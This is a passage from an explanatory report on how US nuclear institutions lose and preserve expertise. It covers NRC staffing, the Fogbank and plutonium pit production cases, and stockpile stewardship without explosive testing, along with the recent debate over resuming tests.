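Nieh credited the ADVANCE Act with savings equal to 30 full-time staff in licensing and 40 in oversight, along with cuts in administrative support that he did not quantify. Those 70 positions equal only about 15% of the net loss of 451 permanent staff over the 16 months, though the comparison is not exact because some of the staff who left worked in administration. The approach also depends on people who can judge which risks matter, and the agency lists senior risk engineers among its shortages.

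The main argument for optimism is that review times have improved a great deal. The NRC extended the license of the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, its fastest renewal of that kind. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the committee's chair, said this nearly halved the time and cost that were normal two years earlier. The agency also issued a construction permit for an advanced reactor by the American developer TerraPower months ahead of schedule. Nieh said 15 operating reactors had their licenses renewed over the past year.

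These results are evidence against any claim that the departures have already crippled the agency. They are much weaker evidence that it is as competent as before, because reviews can speed up for reasons unrelated to the skill of the staff. At the hearing, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted TerraPower's chief executive as saying that he had seen progress at the NRC for four or five years, which would mean the improvement began well before the departures. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended that commissioners set realistic deadlines for their own votes and keep to them, which could shorten reviews without changing the technical work. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the NRC's chief data officer gave AI tools some of the credit for faster reviews.

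The effects of losing expertise also appear after a delay. Experienced reviewers may have done much of the work on a permit before they retired. License renewals require knowledge that is still fairly common in the NRC, because the agency has overseen the reactors for decades. A careless review can also finish sooner than a careful one. If a reviewer misses a design flaw, the approval looks like a success until the flaw causes trouble, perhaps many years later.

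Inspection figures are also hard to interpret. The NRC did not complete some of its planned reactor inspections in 2025, which it attributed to the government shutdown that began on 1 October. Early in 2026 it scaled back its main inspection program because it judged the industry's safety performance to be good. Any later fall in total inspection hours could reflect either that decision or a shortage of inspectors.

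An independent check on the quality of the work would be more informative than either measure, and the agency's inspector general could provide one. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) issued 13 audit and evaluation reports between April and September 2025, covering the NRC and a separate board that oversees safety at defense nuclear sites. FedScoop reported that the 2027 budget proposal would cut the office's funds by 24.2%, far more than it would cut those of the NRC as a whole.

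The existing evidence fits both accounts reasonably well. Crowell predicts delays or weak reviews once several unfamiliar designs arrive together, which is easier to test than the other predictions.

### Reorganization and closure in Britain, France and Germany

Other countries have put their nuclear regulators through different kinds of upheaval, which helps to show what was peculiar to the American case.

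Britain changed the legal status of its regulator partly to make recruitment easier. Its nuclear inspectorate had struggled to compete with industry on pay for experienced engineers while it was part of a larger government safety agency. In 2014 the Office for Nuclear Regulation became a public corporation with more freedom over its staffing and finances. In the United States, Congress instead kept the NRC as it was and gave it special powers for particular posts, which managers then had to decide to use.

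France reorganized its nuclear regulator without a mass resignation offer. On 1 January 2025 it merged its nuclear safety authority, which made the regulatory decisions, with the institute that supplied most of the technical analysis behind them, forming the ASNR. Supporters wanted to pool scarce experts before a new round of reactor building. Many of the institute's staff had protested, and opponents warned that specialists would leave and that experts would become less independent of the decision-makers. If the ASNR loses many specialists in its first few years, their ages and reasons for leaving will show whether the merger or retirement was the larger cause.

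Germany's regulators have the opposite workload problem to the NRC's. The country closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, but authorities must still oversee reactor dismantling and radioactive waste storage for decades. They need new specialists in a field that students may reasonably see as closing down. American plans for new reactors should make nuclear careers more attractive to students, but they also give companies a reason to outbid the NRC for those students once trained.

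## Recording what experts know, and what records miss

The NRC's toolkits for departing staff were a hurried way to record what people know. An organization with more time can choose methods ranging from a one-hour interview to years of working side by side. The quicker methods mostly recover what the expert could have written down but never did. Tacit knowledge is much harder to draw out, and it is unclear whether it can be recorded at all.

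### From choosing the expert to sharing the job

The regulator's earthquake specialist is an easy choice, because any scoring of posts by risk puts hers at the top. Other choices are harder, and managers can improve them with little effort by asking staff whom they phone when a result looks wrong. Staff sometimes name a technician with no senior title. Selection tends to fail when an organization waits for volunteers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes in its magazine a team that has made more than 100 video recordings of staff in eight years. Managers encourage people to come forward, and many do so shortly before they retire. Relying on volunteers does not necessarily lead the team to the scarcest knowledge.

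In a structured interview, the interviewer draws up questions from the expert's procedures and recent cases and works through them in order. The earthquake specialist could explain which published formulas she distrusts, which old reports contain errors and whom she calls at other agencies. A few sessions of an hour or two, plus time to correct the transcript, would capture much of this. But the interviewer must know enough to ask useful follow-up questions, and experts often stop noticing what they do well. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that one weapons designer tried and failed to put all his knowledge into a classified textbook, because it was "too dynamic".

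An interviewer can also ask an expert to recount a real decision, such as a reactor site she nearly rejected. The interviewer then goes back through the story with her, asking at each turning point what she noticed, what else she considered and what would have changed her mind. A single case may take half a day. People often mention warning signs in a story that they would leave out of a general account, but they also tidy their memories, recalling a lucky guess as a reasoned choice.

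Around 2000, Los Alamos brought back John Richter, a retired designer credited with 42 tested warheads who had specialized in fixing other people's faulty designs. Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* describes how students on the laboratory's course for new designers had to find out what changes Richter had made and explain scientifically why they worked. They probably could not have learned this from the files alone. Donald McCoy, who ran the laboratory's simulation program, told Fialka that designers had made many changes under deadline pressure without recording them, and that nobody had updated the drawings. Richter doubted that a computer program could ever hold all the secrets.

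A concept map is a diagram that shows an expert's ideas in boxes, with labeled lines connecting them. For example, a line labeled "causes" might run from "soft soil" to "stronger shaking". The expert and an interviewer can draw a useful map in a few sessions. A newcomer can learn from it which topics depend on which, but not how to carry out a review, and someone has to redraw it when the field changes. Los Alamos built a very large concept map, which it calls a knowledge graph, to index its weapons documents. Staff first interviewed weapons experts and charted the links between concepts by hand. This was so slow that they now use AI to extract terms from the documents, and experts can then review those terms.

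A film can preserve movements that nobody would think to describe. The expert needs perhaps a day to prepare, demonstrate and comment, but the viewer cannot ask questions or be corrected. Jill Gibson, who writes for Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, needed correction when she trained at a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which technicians handle radioactive material through heavy built-in gloves. She instinctively pinched objects between finger and thumb, which can strain the muscles. Her trainer, Daniel Garcia, put his own hands into the box beside hers and showed her how to grip with the whole hand. The laboratory's own recordings mostly feature experts talking about processes and decisions, so they are closer to interviews than to demonstrations.

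Archives hold far more than any expert could dictate, but a reader who was not there may not know which drawing went out of date or which measurement the team distrusted. In an annotated archive, veterans add this information as notes. Ten minutes of a veteran's time can save a successor from misreading a document, but there are far too many documents to annotate them all. Los Alamos staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the papers the laboratory has built up over eight decades. Veterans therefore have to pick the few that matter, and they can annotate only what somebody wrote down.

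Overlap between the expert and her successor is the only method here in which the learner does real work while the expert corrects it. It is probably the best way to pass on tacit knowledge, but it is also the most expensive, because it requires two salaries for one post, and it takes up a good part of the expert's working week. The successor may also pick up the expert's mistakes, and even a long overlap can teach him too little if few hard cases come up. If the earthquake specialist's successor sees only two difficult applications in two years, he will have learned her routine but not much of her judgment.

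### What Los Alamos and Livermore have kept

Los Alamos keeps its weapons records in the National Security Research Center, a library it founded in 2019 that holds tens of millions of items. Librarians, historians and data engineers are digitizing the collection, and they expect a new high-speed scanner to do the work of 8 to 10 ordinary ones. Making the contents usable is harder than scanning them. Older text-recognition software often misread handwritten and typed pages, so they were badly indexed. With better software, researchers can now search more than two million documents. Jennifer Roos, who leads the technical side of the search project, points out that most of the people who wrote these documents have left.

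The collection's biggest gaps date from long before the scanning began. Ron Cosimi, a physicist who once directed nuclear tests, says scientists in the testing years were too busy to preserve knowledge and passed it from person to person. "Now a lot of it is gone," he says. Fialka reported that for several years after testing ended in 1992, there was little effort to recruit new experts or record what the old ones knew.

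The team designing the W93, a new submarine warhead, is trying to avoid this by documenting its decisions as it makes them, so that later designers will have the reasons as people understood them at the time. Note-taking takes time from work with deadlines, which is why the previous generation did so little of it. Los Alamos National Laboratory has also packaged the background information that new W93 staff need, and estimates that this saves each of them 55 hours of searching. That saving is useful but small compared with a learning period of several years.

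Livermore has shown that people can still learn a lot from old raw data. The United States held 210 nuclear tests in the atmosphere before a 1963 treaty ended them, according to the physicist Roy Schwitters, and high-speed cameras filmed them. The films sat in vaults around the country, slowly decaying, until Livermore physicist Greg Spriggs led a project to find and scan them. When the laboratory released the first batch in 2017, his team had located about 6,500 of an estimated 10,000 films and scanned about 4,200. The original analysts had measured the films by hand, and Spriggs found that some results were off by 20% or 30%. A laboratory that had kept only the old tables of results would have kept those errors too. The weapons laboratories have also copied data from many of the later underground tests onto modern media, which scientists use to check computer models.

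Scientists cannot learn to design a weapon from good data alone. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that Livermore neither gave scientists of different generations enough demanding work to do together nor captured tacit knowledge in its data system. Buffett was an Air Force nurse and squadron commander studying at the service's war college, and some of her claims go too far. She wrote that neither the Energy Department nor the Defense Department had recognized the possible loss of tacit knowledge, but Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory, had been running its designers' course for more than a decade. Her central worry is more persuasive. Looking after existing warheads gives Livermore's scientists narrower practice than they once got from designing, testing and replacing warheads in a continuous cycle.

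Los Alamos has a shortage of mentors for a different reason. Brian Albright, a senior physicist there, says that more than half of the staff have worked at the laboratory for under five years, so relatively few people are available to teach the many newcomers. David Moir, who came to Los Alamos 54 years ago as a graduate student, proposed a mentoring program for people with new bachelor's degrees in physics, hired to work at a facility that takes X-ray images of mock weapon components. They spend about six months beside the machine's operators and then do research under its physicists. The program took three people in its first year and four in its second.

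### Can a country forget how to build nuclear weapons?

In 1995 MacKenzie and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi argued that it could. Their argument has three steps:

1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, data and drawings.
2. People acquire tacit knowledge by working with someone who has it, or by long practice of their own. They cannot get it from documents.
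3. If designing, building and testing stop for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody will have the skill. A country could develop it again, but this would be closer to reinventing the weapon than to copying it.

They thought that a ban on testing might bring some of this about without anyone intending it, and called the result an "accidental uninvention".

MacKenzie and Spinardi based their claim that weapons work needs tacit knowledge partly on the history of wartime Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory, from 1942, provided for 43 people, and the physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that putting a bomb together would be easy once the material was available. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on practical engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. This is good evidence that physics was not enough,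 but weaker evidence that the other knowledge needed was tacit, because engineers might have been able to write much of it down, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede.

Their interviews with nearly 50 current and retired members of the weapons laboratories make the case better. Interviewees said that even the best computer models left out important physics. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25% of it. Deciding which results to trust took judgment, which new designers developed over five to ten years of working beside senior colleagues. One interviewee thought that the country had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Many interviewees opposed a test ban, which gave them a motive to stress what computers could not do. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists,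 who had more reason to defend their models.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that documents cannot replace practice, citing Soviet and British attempts to copy the American atomic bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number, and he later said that the description had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Britain had the help of more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos. Its early plans allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, but by 1952 the program employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

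| Country | Program began | First test | Years taken | Significant contact with people from an earlier program | Began by copying an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

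Neither country that began by copying was faster than the original program, as one would expect if documents leave out something important. The table fits less well with the idea that people learn the skill mainly from other people. Britain had both a design and experienced staff, yet took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only the design. But Britain had fewer resources, and every country had to make its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon. The times are therefore a poor guide to how long the design work alone would have taken, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge.

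The strongest evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is that later weapons programs worked. France and China had no experienced teachers, and the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded. Scientists can evidently rebuild the skill from published physics, general engineering and a great deal of experiment. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that this was reinvention, at enormous expense, and they point to Iraq, which bought equipment and collected the available literature from the 1970s onward but had no weapon by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people. Israeli bombing and blocked purchases also held Iraq back, so its failure doesn't show how much the lack of skilled people mattered.

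A country rebuilding a lost capability today would also have advantages that the wartime scientists lacked. It would know that the task was possible, which alone saves a lot of effort, and it could recruit from civil nuclear power, which uses some of the same skills. Public information can take even beginners part of the way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how Livermore, in the 1960s, asked three physicists with no weapons experience to attempt a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but that is weak evidence about the workshop skills that gave real programs most of their trouble.

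All this makes complete uninvention unlikely while the records and a nuclear industry survive. It is much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that a lapsed skill is slow and expensive to recover. Later researchers have mostly focused on what that would mean for disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one factor that could make giving up nuclear weapons harder to reverse. For a laboratory that has to keep its weapons working, the same erosion is a threat.

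The American laboratories continued some weapons work after 1992, so nobody has seen the effect of two generations without practice. Some production skills did fall out of use, however, and two of them later had to be revived.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's Trident submarine missiles. Workers made it in the 1980s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make it. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed, government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the two reasons the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave: NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee tried for several years to reproduce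 the material and could not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

The first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO found that the NNSA spent $69 million addressing the production problems and that the delay caused logistical difficulties for the Navy.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the episode revealed bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO's findings give this some support, since NNSA had known that Fogbank was one of the program's highest risks and had drawn up a plan to deal with it, but did not carry the plan out effectively. An NNSA spokesman denied that the agency had lost crucial skills, though he called the retention of experienced scientists "an ongoing concern". Still, the managers would not have needed a plan if the agency had kept people who could make the material.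 GAO also recommended that future schedules include time for unexpected technical trouble, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented, noting that the same weakness persisted in newer warhead programs.

The records had left out something that the original workers did not know either, so no exit interview could have captured it. Los Alamos later explained in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* that the old product had depended on a feature of the starting material whose importance nobody had recognized. The modern version lacked that feature until engineers worked out why their results differed. The case does not quite fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, since the missing knowledge was not part of anyone's manual skill or judgment. The old process worked, and people had no need to know why as long as they kept running it the same way.

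The Fogbank case supports the claim that an organization can lose a skill it stops using. But the NNSA had lost both the people and most of the records, so the case doesn't show whether better records would have been enough. Engineers did recover the process within years, and the NNSA has since completed the W76 refurbishment.

### Restarting plutonium pit production

Plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, are a better test of what good records can do. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made thousands of them before production stopped in 1989, and the plant closed permanently in 1992. In December 1996 the government chose Los Alamos to make a small number each year, but the laboratory took more than a decade to produce any for the stockpile. Production then lapsed again, which Schwitters called a classic case of "use it or lose it". In 2018 Los Alamos was making 3 to 5 pits a year,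 while Congress wanted 30 to 80 a year by 2030.

Rocky Flats left plenty of records. Jason Kritter, who directs Los Alamos's data division, says the plant's teams documented every process in detail and that this material still helps people make better decisions. In *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?*, MacInnes reports that Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said designers there were reading the plant's original build books to find "the secret recipe". MacInnes adds that nobody had fully digitized the practical knowledge behind the work. Scanning the books would make them easier to search, but even a complete written procedure may not tell a beginner what a skilled technician would notice.

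Los Alamos is the only place in the United States where technicians build pits, so it cannot hire people who already know how and has to teach them in person. Since 2020 its training academy has taught nearly 1,000 people to work in gloveboxes and handle nuclear material. They practice in a mock facility with no radioactive material, where each trainer teaches three students at a time and then assesses them one by one. Trainees then learn particular processes from mentors, and they have to requalify every two years. The academy depends on experienced trainers such as Garcia, who spent 19 years working in gloveboxes at the plutonium facility, whereas the Fogbank engineers had almost no experienced people to ask.

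It is hard to say how much of the delay came from lost skill. Schwitters blamed much of it on management and stop-start demand, and a new production line also needs money, equipment and space. The cost is also unclear. The NNSA still had no full schedule for its plutonium work and no lifetime cost estimate that met GAO's standards, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). Without such an estimate, nobody can compare the cost of restarting production with what it would have cost to keep a small production team going after 1992.

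Schwitters proposed making pits continuously in small batches, for every type of weapon in the stockpile, and building a reserve for later refurbishments. The government would have to pay for some pits years before it needed them, but technicians would always have work they could use to train their successors.

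## How stockpile stewardship replaced nuclear tests

US weapons designers used to stay in practice by designing nuclear devices and exploding them. They have not exploded one since 1992, whereas technicians who make pits can still practice by making more. Stockpile stewardship, the US program that maintains and assesses nuclear weapons without explosive tests, gives designers other ways to check their judgment.

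### What designers learned from a test

By its own count, the United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). That is about 22 a year. In *Without Testing* (2014), the plutonium specialist Martz described the routine at Los Alamos. Designers learned enough about the materials to make "a pretty good guess" about how a device would perform, then buried it in Nevada and detonated it. The device usually worked, but when it didn't, they could not always explain why.

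Test results were secret from the outside world, but colleagues and managers within the laboratory could see whether the prediction a designer had committed to came true. George Miller, who later directed Livermore, saw this happen in 1974, when he joined a team whose design used concepts that the existing design tools could not handle. After the device did not perform as expected, Miller took over the group, which designed, built and successfully tested a completely new version in about four months.

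Nuclear tests were weak evidence that the stockpile was reliable. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, writes that the laboratories rarely tested a weapon in anything like the form the military would use, and never ran enough tests for meaningful statistics. Instruments recorded little of what happened inside the explosion, so scientists inferred the yield and a few other general features. Certifying a weapon was always a matter of expert judgment. If Miller is right, the tests may have been most valuable for showing the experts when their judgment was wrong.

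### How testing ended

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, and the United States held its last, code-named Divider, on 23 September 1992. That year Congress imposed a temporary moratorium and barred any test after September 1996 unless another country held one. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since tested, which lifted the legal ban, so the moratorium now depends on presidential policy. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty, which is still not in force, would ban any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

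The weapons laboratories had traditionally opposed such a ban. In March 1992 Miller told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing, partly because they could erode designers' expertise and judgment. Victor Reis, who took charge of the Energy Department's weapons programs in August 1993, needed an approach that both the laboratories and the Pentagon would accept. In Spivey (2020), *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, he recalls asking each laboratory director to send one senior designer and one senior scientist to a private meeting. He told them they would probably build no more new weapons and hold no more tests.

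Pentagon officials objected that they always tested their airplanes before flying them. Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did, and said someone should ask them again every year.

When a complete device worked in a Nevada test, laboratory designers could assume that its parts worked too. Once testing stopped, they had to study each material and physical process separately and calculate from the results whether the whole weapon would work. Martz calls testing "the world's biggest shortcut" because it had let designers do without much of that science.

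### Inspecting old weapons and testing parts of them

Surveillance is the most routine substitute for nuclear tests. Technicians regularly take sample weapons apart, and scientists investigate anything unusual they find. The work exercises diagnostic judgment because scientists must decide, for example, whether a patch of corrosion is new, what caused it and whether it is likely to spread. In 1997 Martz began a program at Los Alamos to study how every material in a weapon ages. Its funding started at $7 million and grew fivefold within a few years.

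Research on plutonium shows how much inspection can reveal. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) describes a joint study by Los Alamos and Livermore. (The council is an advisory body unrelated to the nuclear regulator with the same initials.) Scientists examined plutonium up to 46 years old and other samples artificially aged to the equivalent of 65 years. This work contributed to a 2007 report by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, and supported the conclusion that pits could last at least 85 years. The laboratories then dropped planned studies of other plutonium alloys. Researchers have since identified aging effects that the study had not considered, though later data on the main alloy showed no sudden decline up to an equivalent age of 150 years.

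Inspectors can establish that a part has changed, but scientists need experiments to determine whether the weapon would still work. In a subcritical experiment, they use chemical explosives to shock plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had conducted 34 by May 2024, or about one a year since testing ended, and NNSA plans three a year by the end of the decade. In other experiments, they use powerful X-ray machines to photograph mock weapon components as they implode.

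These experiments preserve part of the old discipline, because designers still make predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Scientists can also repeat an experiment, which Schwitters notes is impossible with the old underground tests. He describes a newer kind of subcritical experiment that lets them compare fresh and aged plutonium. But these experiments all stop before the nuclear explosion would begin, so designers get no practice at predicting the later stages or judging how a small early error would affect them.

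### Laser fusion and computer simulation

At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, scientists fire lasers at a tiny capsule of fusion fuel to study matter at temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion. In December 2022 they achieved ignition, which means the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered to it. Of all the substitutes for nuclear tests, these experiments are probably the closest to the old check on a designer's prediction, because a team has to predict how a difficult experiment will turn out and soon learns whether it was right.

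Livermore had hoped to reach ignition by 2012 but missed that date, partly because its simulations had been too optimistic. Miller treats the eventual success as evidence that the laboratories can solve very hard problems that combine several sciences. That seems fair, but the delay is also evidence that excellent scientists with excellent computer programs can be wrong for years. Work on fusion capsules also covers only part of a weapon designer's job, and gives little practice in judging, for example, whether a change in a factory process matters.

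Scientists combine all this evidence in computer simulations. Jas Mercer-Smith, a colleague of Martz, used to describe stewardship as nuclear testing in a computer. The computers are now about ten million times more powerful than thirty years ago. Designers in the testing era had to adjust their models to fit individual tests, and sometimes had to adjust them differently for two tests of closely related designs. Miller reports that current models can reproduce the results for broad categories of warhead, often without significant adjustment, although no single approach yet reproduces the whole test record.

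The laboratories have also solved problems that they could tolerate while testing continued. From the 1960s on, when Livermore scientists simulated past tests, the explosions seemed to violate the law of conservation of energy. The discrepancy became urgent only after 1992, when designers could no longer rely on new tests. Scientists eventually resolved it with better theory, simulations and experiments.

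Running simulations gives scientists practice in judging which physical effects matter and how far to trust a model. It gives them much less practice at predicting unknown results, because the results of the old tests are already in the archive. A modeler who knows the measured yield can keep adjusting the model until it matches, perhaps for the wrong reason. The archive also contains no test of any current weapon at its present age. Scientists therefore have to measure aged materials separately, and Schwitters warns that simulations cannot capture the very small physical scales thought to matter in aging.

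### The annual assessment

Answering Shalikashvili's question became a formal procedure, which Congress wrote into law in the defense act for fiscal year 2003. The directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, each assess the stockpile every year. They report to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defense, and must state whether a nuclear test is necessary.

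In the process Miller describes, all the reviewers receive the same data. The team responsible for each weapon presents its evaluation to its laboratory's director. Scientists from the other design laboratory give the director an independent assessment based on their own calculations, and an internal "red team" looks for weaknesses. The head of Strategic Command has a separate panel of experts.

Peer review gives weapons scientists practice that the technical tools cannot provide in deciding how confident to be and defending that confidence to people able to redo the work. The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore, which developed as they competed to design the next weapon, helps. But a rival laboratory can only check a calculation with another calculation, not a new nuclear test. Because both laboratories rely on the same archive of tests, every review could miss a mistake that both make.

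*Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the two secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical reason to resume testing. That record would look the same whether the weapons are sound or the reviewers have all overlooked the same problem.

### Margins and uncertainties

Reviewers use a shared method, quantification of margins and uncertainties, to express how close a weapon is to failing. The margin, M, is the distance between the weapon's predicted performance and the point at which it would fail. The uncertainty, U, is how far off that prediction might be. The laboratories require M/U to be greater than 1 and prefer it to be much greater.

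Suppose a component has to deliver at least 100 units of output, and the best prediction is 130. The margin (M) is 30. The team has found three sources of error. Imperfect data on materials could shift the output by 12 units, variation in manufacturing by 9, and approximations in the simulation by 8. If these errors are independent, they will often partly cancel, so the team combines them as the square root of 12² + 9² + 8², which gives an uncertainty (U) of 17. M/U is 30/17, or about 1.8, and the component passes.

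If the team has missed an aging effect that could shift the output by another 30 units, the true uncertainty is the square root of 17² + 30², or about 34.5, and M/U is 0.87. The component and the prediction are the same as before, and the arithmetic was correct, but the team was confident only because it had left out the aging effect.

| Situation | Predicted output | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
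| The team's estimate | 130 | 30 | 17 | 1.8 |
| The same three errors all push the same way | 130 | 30 | 29 | 1.03 |
| The team has missed an aging effect | 130 | 30 | 34.5 | 0.87 |
| The effect is still missing, but engineers have raised the output | 145 | 45 | 34.5 | 1.3 |

The second row shows how much the total error could grow if the three errors are not independent. If they all come from one flawed set of old test data, they could add up to 29, nearly the whole margin. The last row shows why Miller wants the laboratories to increase margins whenever they can. With a larger margin, the component would pass even though the team would still be wrong about U. M/U is the factor by which the team can underestimate U before the component fails the requirement.

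Scientists can also raise the ratio by reducing U, which Schwitters hopes the newer subcritical experiments will do. A smaller U is a real gain if it reflects new knowledge, but because U depends partly on expert opinion, it can also shrink when a team merely becomes more confident.

A reviewer also cannot work out the probability of failure from the ratio alone, because it depends on how U is defined. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve. If U is one standard deviation, a ratio of 1.8 implies a failure rate of about 4%. If U is two standard deviations, the same ratio implies a rate of about 1 in 5,000.

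A nuclear test might not have revealed the missing aging effect either, because the predicted output was still above 100 and the device would probably have worked. A measured output far from 130 would have been a strong warning, but designers in the testing era could rarely measure what happened inside a device in such detail.

### Is stewardship good enough?

Miller wrote his assessment in response to Mark Schneider, who had argued in a September 2025 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy that the United States should resume testing. As Miller quotes him, Schneider believes American weapons have become less reliable without tests. He compares stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without ever flying it. He calls the annual certification "a quasi-political exercise" and thinks the laboratories have a vested interest in a program that pays for so much of their research.

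The aircraft comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the laboratories never tested nuclear weapons the way manufacturers test aircraft. Assessments of reliability always depended on judgment, and Miller argues that the people making those judgments now understand the weapons much better than their predecessors did. He is not a neutral source, since he helped create the stewardship program and once directed Livermore. But he had warned Congress against limiting tests before he changed his mind, which makes his support for stewardship more persuasive.

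Schneider's argument about skills is stronger, and Miller partly agrees with it. Miller writes that the skills needed for major changes to a warhead have atrophied, and he names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories. The National Research Council rated the laboratories' systems engineering very highly, but it also found that without full-system tests the staff had fewer chances to use the skills they needed, and often none. This lack of practice matters more now because the laboratories are starting to consider warheads that differ in some details from anything they have tested.

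A few tests would not necessarily help. Miller expects that a small number of demonstrations would probably succeed and could make designers more overconfident. He accepts that a large program of difficult designs, in which designers were free to fail, would cure overconfidence, but he thinks it is unnecessary and too expensive. Using tests to maintain skills would therefore require something like the old testing program, which few people are likely to want to pay for.

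The two men also disagree about cost. Schneider claims that one year's operating budget for the laser facility, about $400 million, would pay for enough testing to assure the stockpile. Miller replies that the test program cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, half of what he says is NNSA's whole budget for weapons research and engineering. The comparison is a little unfair, since the laboratories were then testing many times a year and Schneider wants far fewer tests. But even one test would take money and staff away from the annual assessment.

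Some supporters of testing care more about credibility than about technical knowledge. In 2020, officials in the first Trump administration discussed a test as a way to gain leverage in arms talks with Russia and China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thinks that resuming tests would help those countries catch up, because the United States has conducted more tests and has better computer models. Reis worried that the constant public questioning of the weapons under stewardship might lead adversaries to doubt them.

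An outside review could settle some of the technical questions. Miller recommends one covering all the classified data and says the last such review was in 1999. JASON and the National Research Council have since studied narrower subjects. People without security clearances can't do a full review themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* criticizes NNSA for completely blacking out documents on pits, although the agency often cites plutonium aging to justify its spending on new pits.

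### The argument over resuming tests since 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Weeks earlier, the laboratories had again certified the stockpile without asking for a test, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA, had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would not advise testing. Within days of Trump's post, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that the planned tests were "system tests" with no nuclear explosions, the Associated Press (2025) reported. CNN reported that energy officials hoped to steer the White House toward a plan like this.

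The phrase "equal basis" could also refer to very small nuclear explosions. Since 2019, the State Department has accused Russia of experiments that produced some nuclear yield. In February 2026 it accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The organization that monitors compliance with the test ban treaty detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to determine their cause.

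Very low-yield tests would do little to improve designers' judgment. American scientists tried some between 1958 and 1961, and Miller considers them unreasonably expensive for the data they provide. He thinks well-instrumented subcritical experiments are significantly more useful. If the United States matched the tests that Russia and China may be conducting, it could therefore end the moratorium without giving its designers much practice.

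Officials have since been inconsistent about testing. In a memo of 11 February 2026, the NNSA told the laboratories to carry out the president's directive on testing as part of its objectives for the end of 2028 (Salem, *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity*, 2026). In May, Wright said explosive tests were unnecessary, though he and Williams acknowledged that the president could still order one (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026). In August, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said China's suspected tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing.

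The budget request for fiscal year 2027 contains no separate item for nuclear testing, but NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010 and pays for it through other programs. It aims to be able to conduct a test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. Under a 2022 policy, a test at the 36-month deadline could use limited instruments, so it might show that a weapon worked but not much about why.

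The United States showed some signs of restraint in the fall of 2026. On 30 September, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small foreign nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The United States had still not resumed explosive nuclear testing in mid-November, when the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov warned that tests could restart around the world and that Russia would respond (Moskva 24, 2026).

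## Training weapons designers who have never seen a nuclear test

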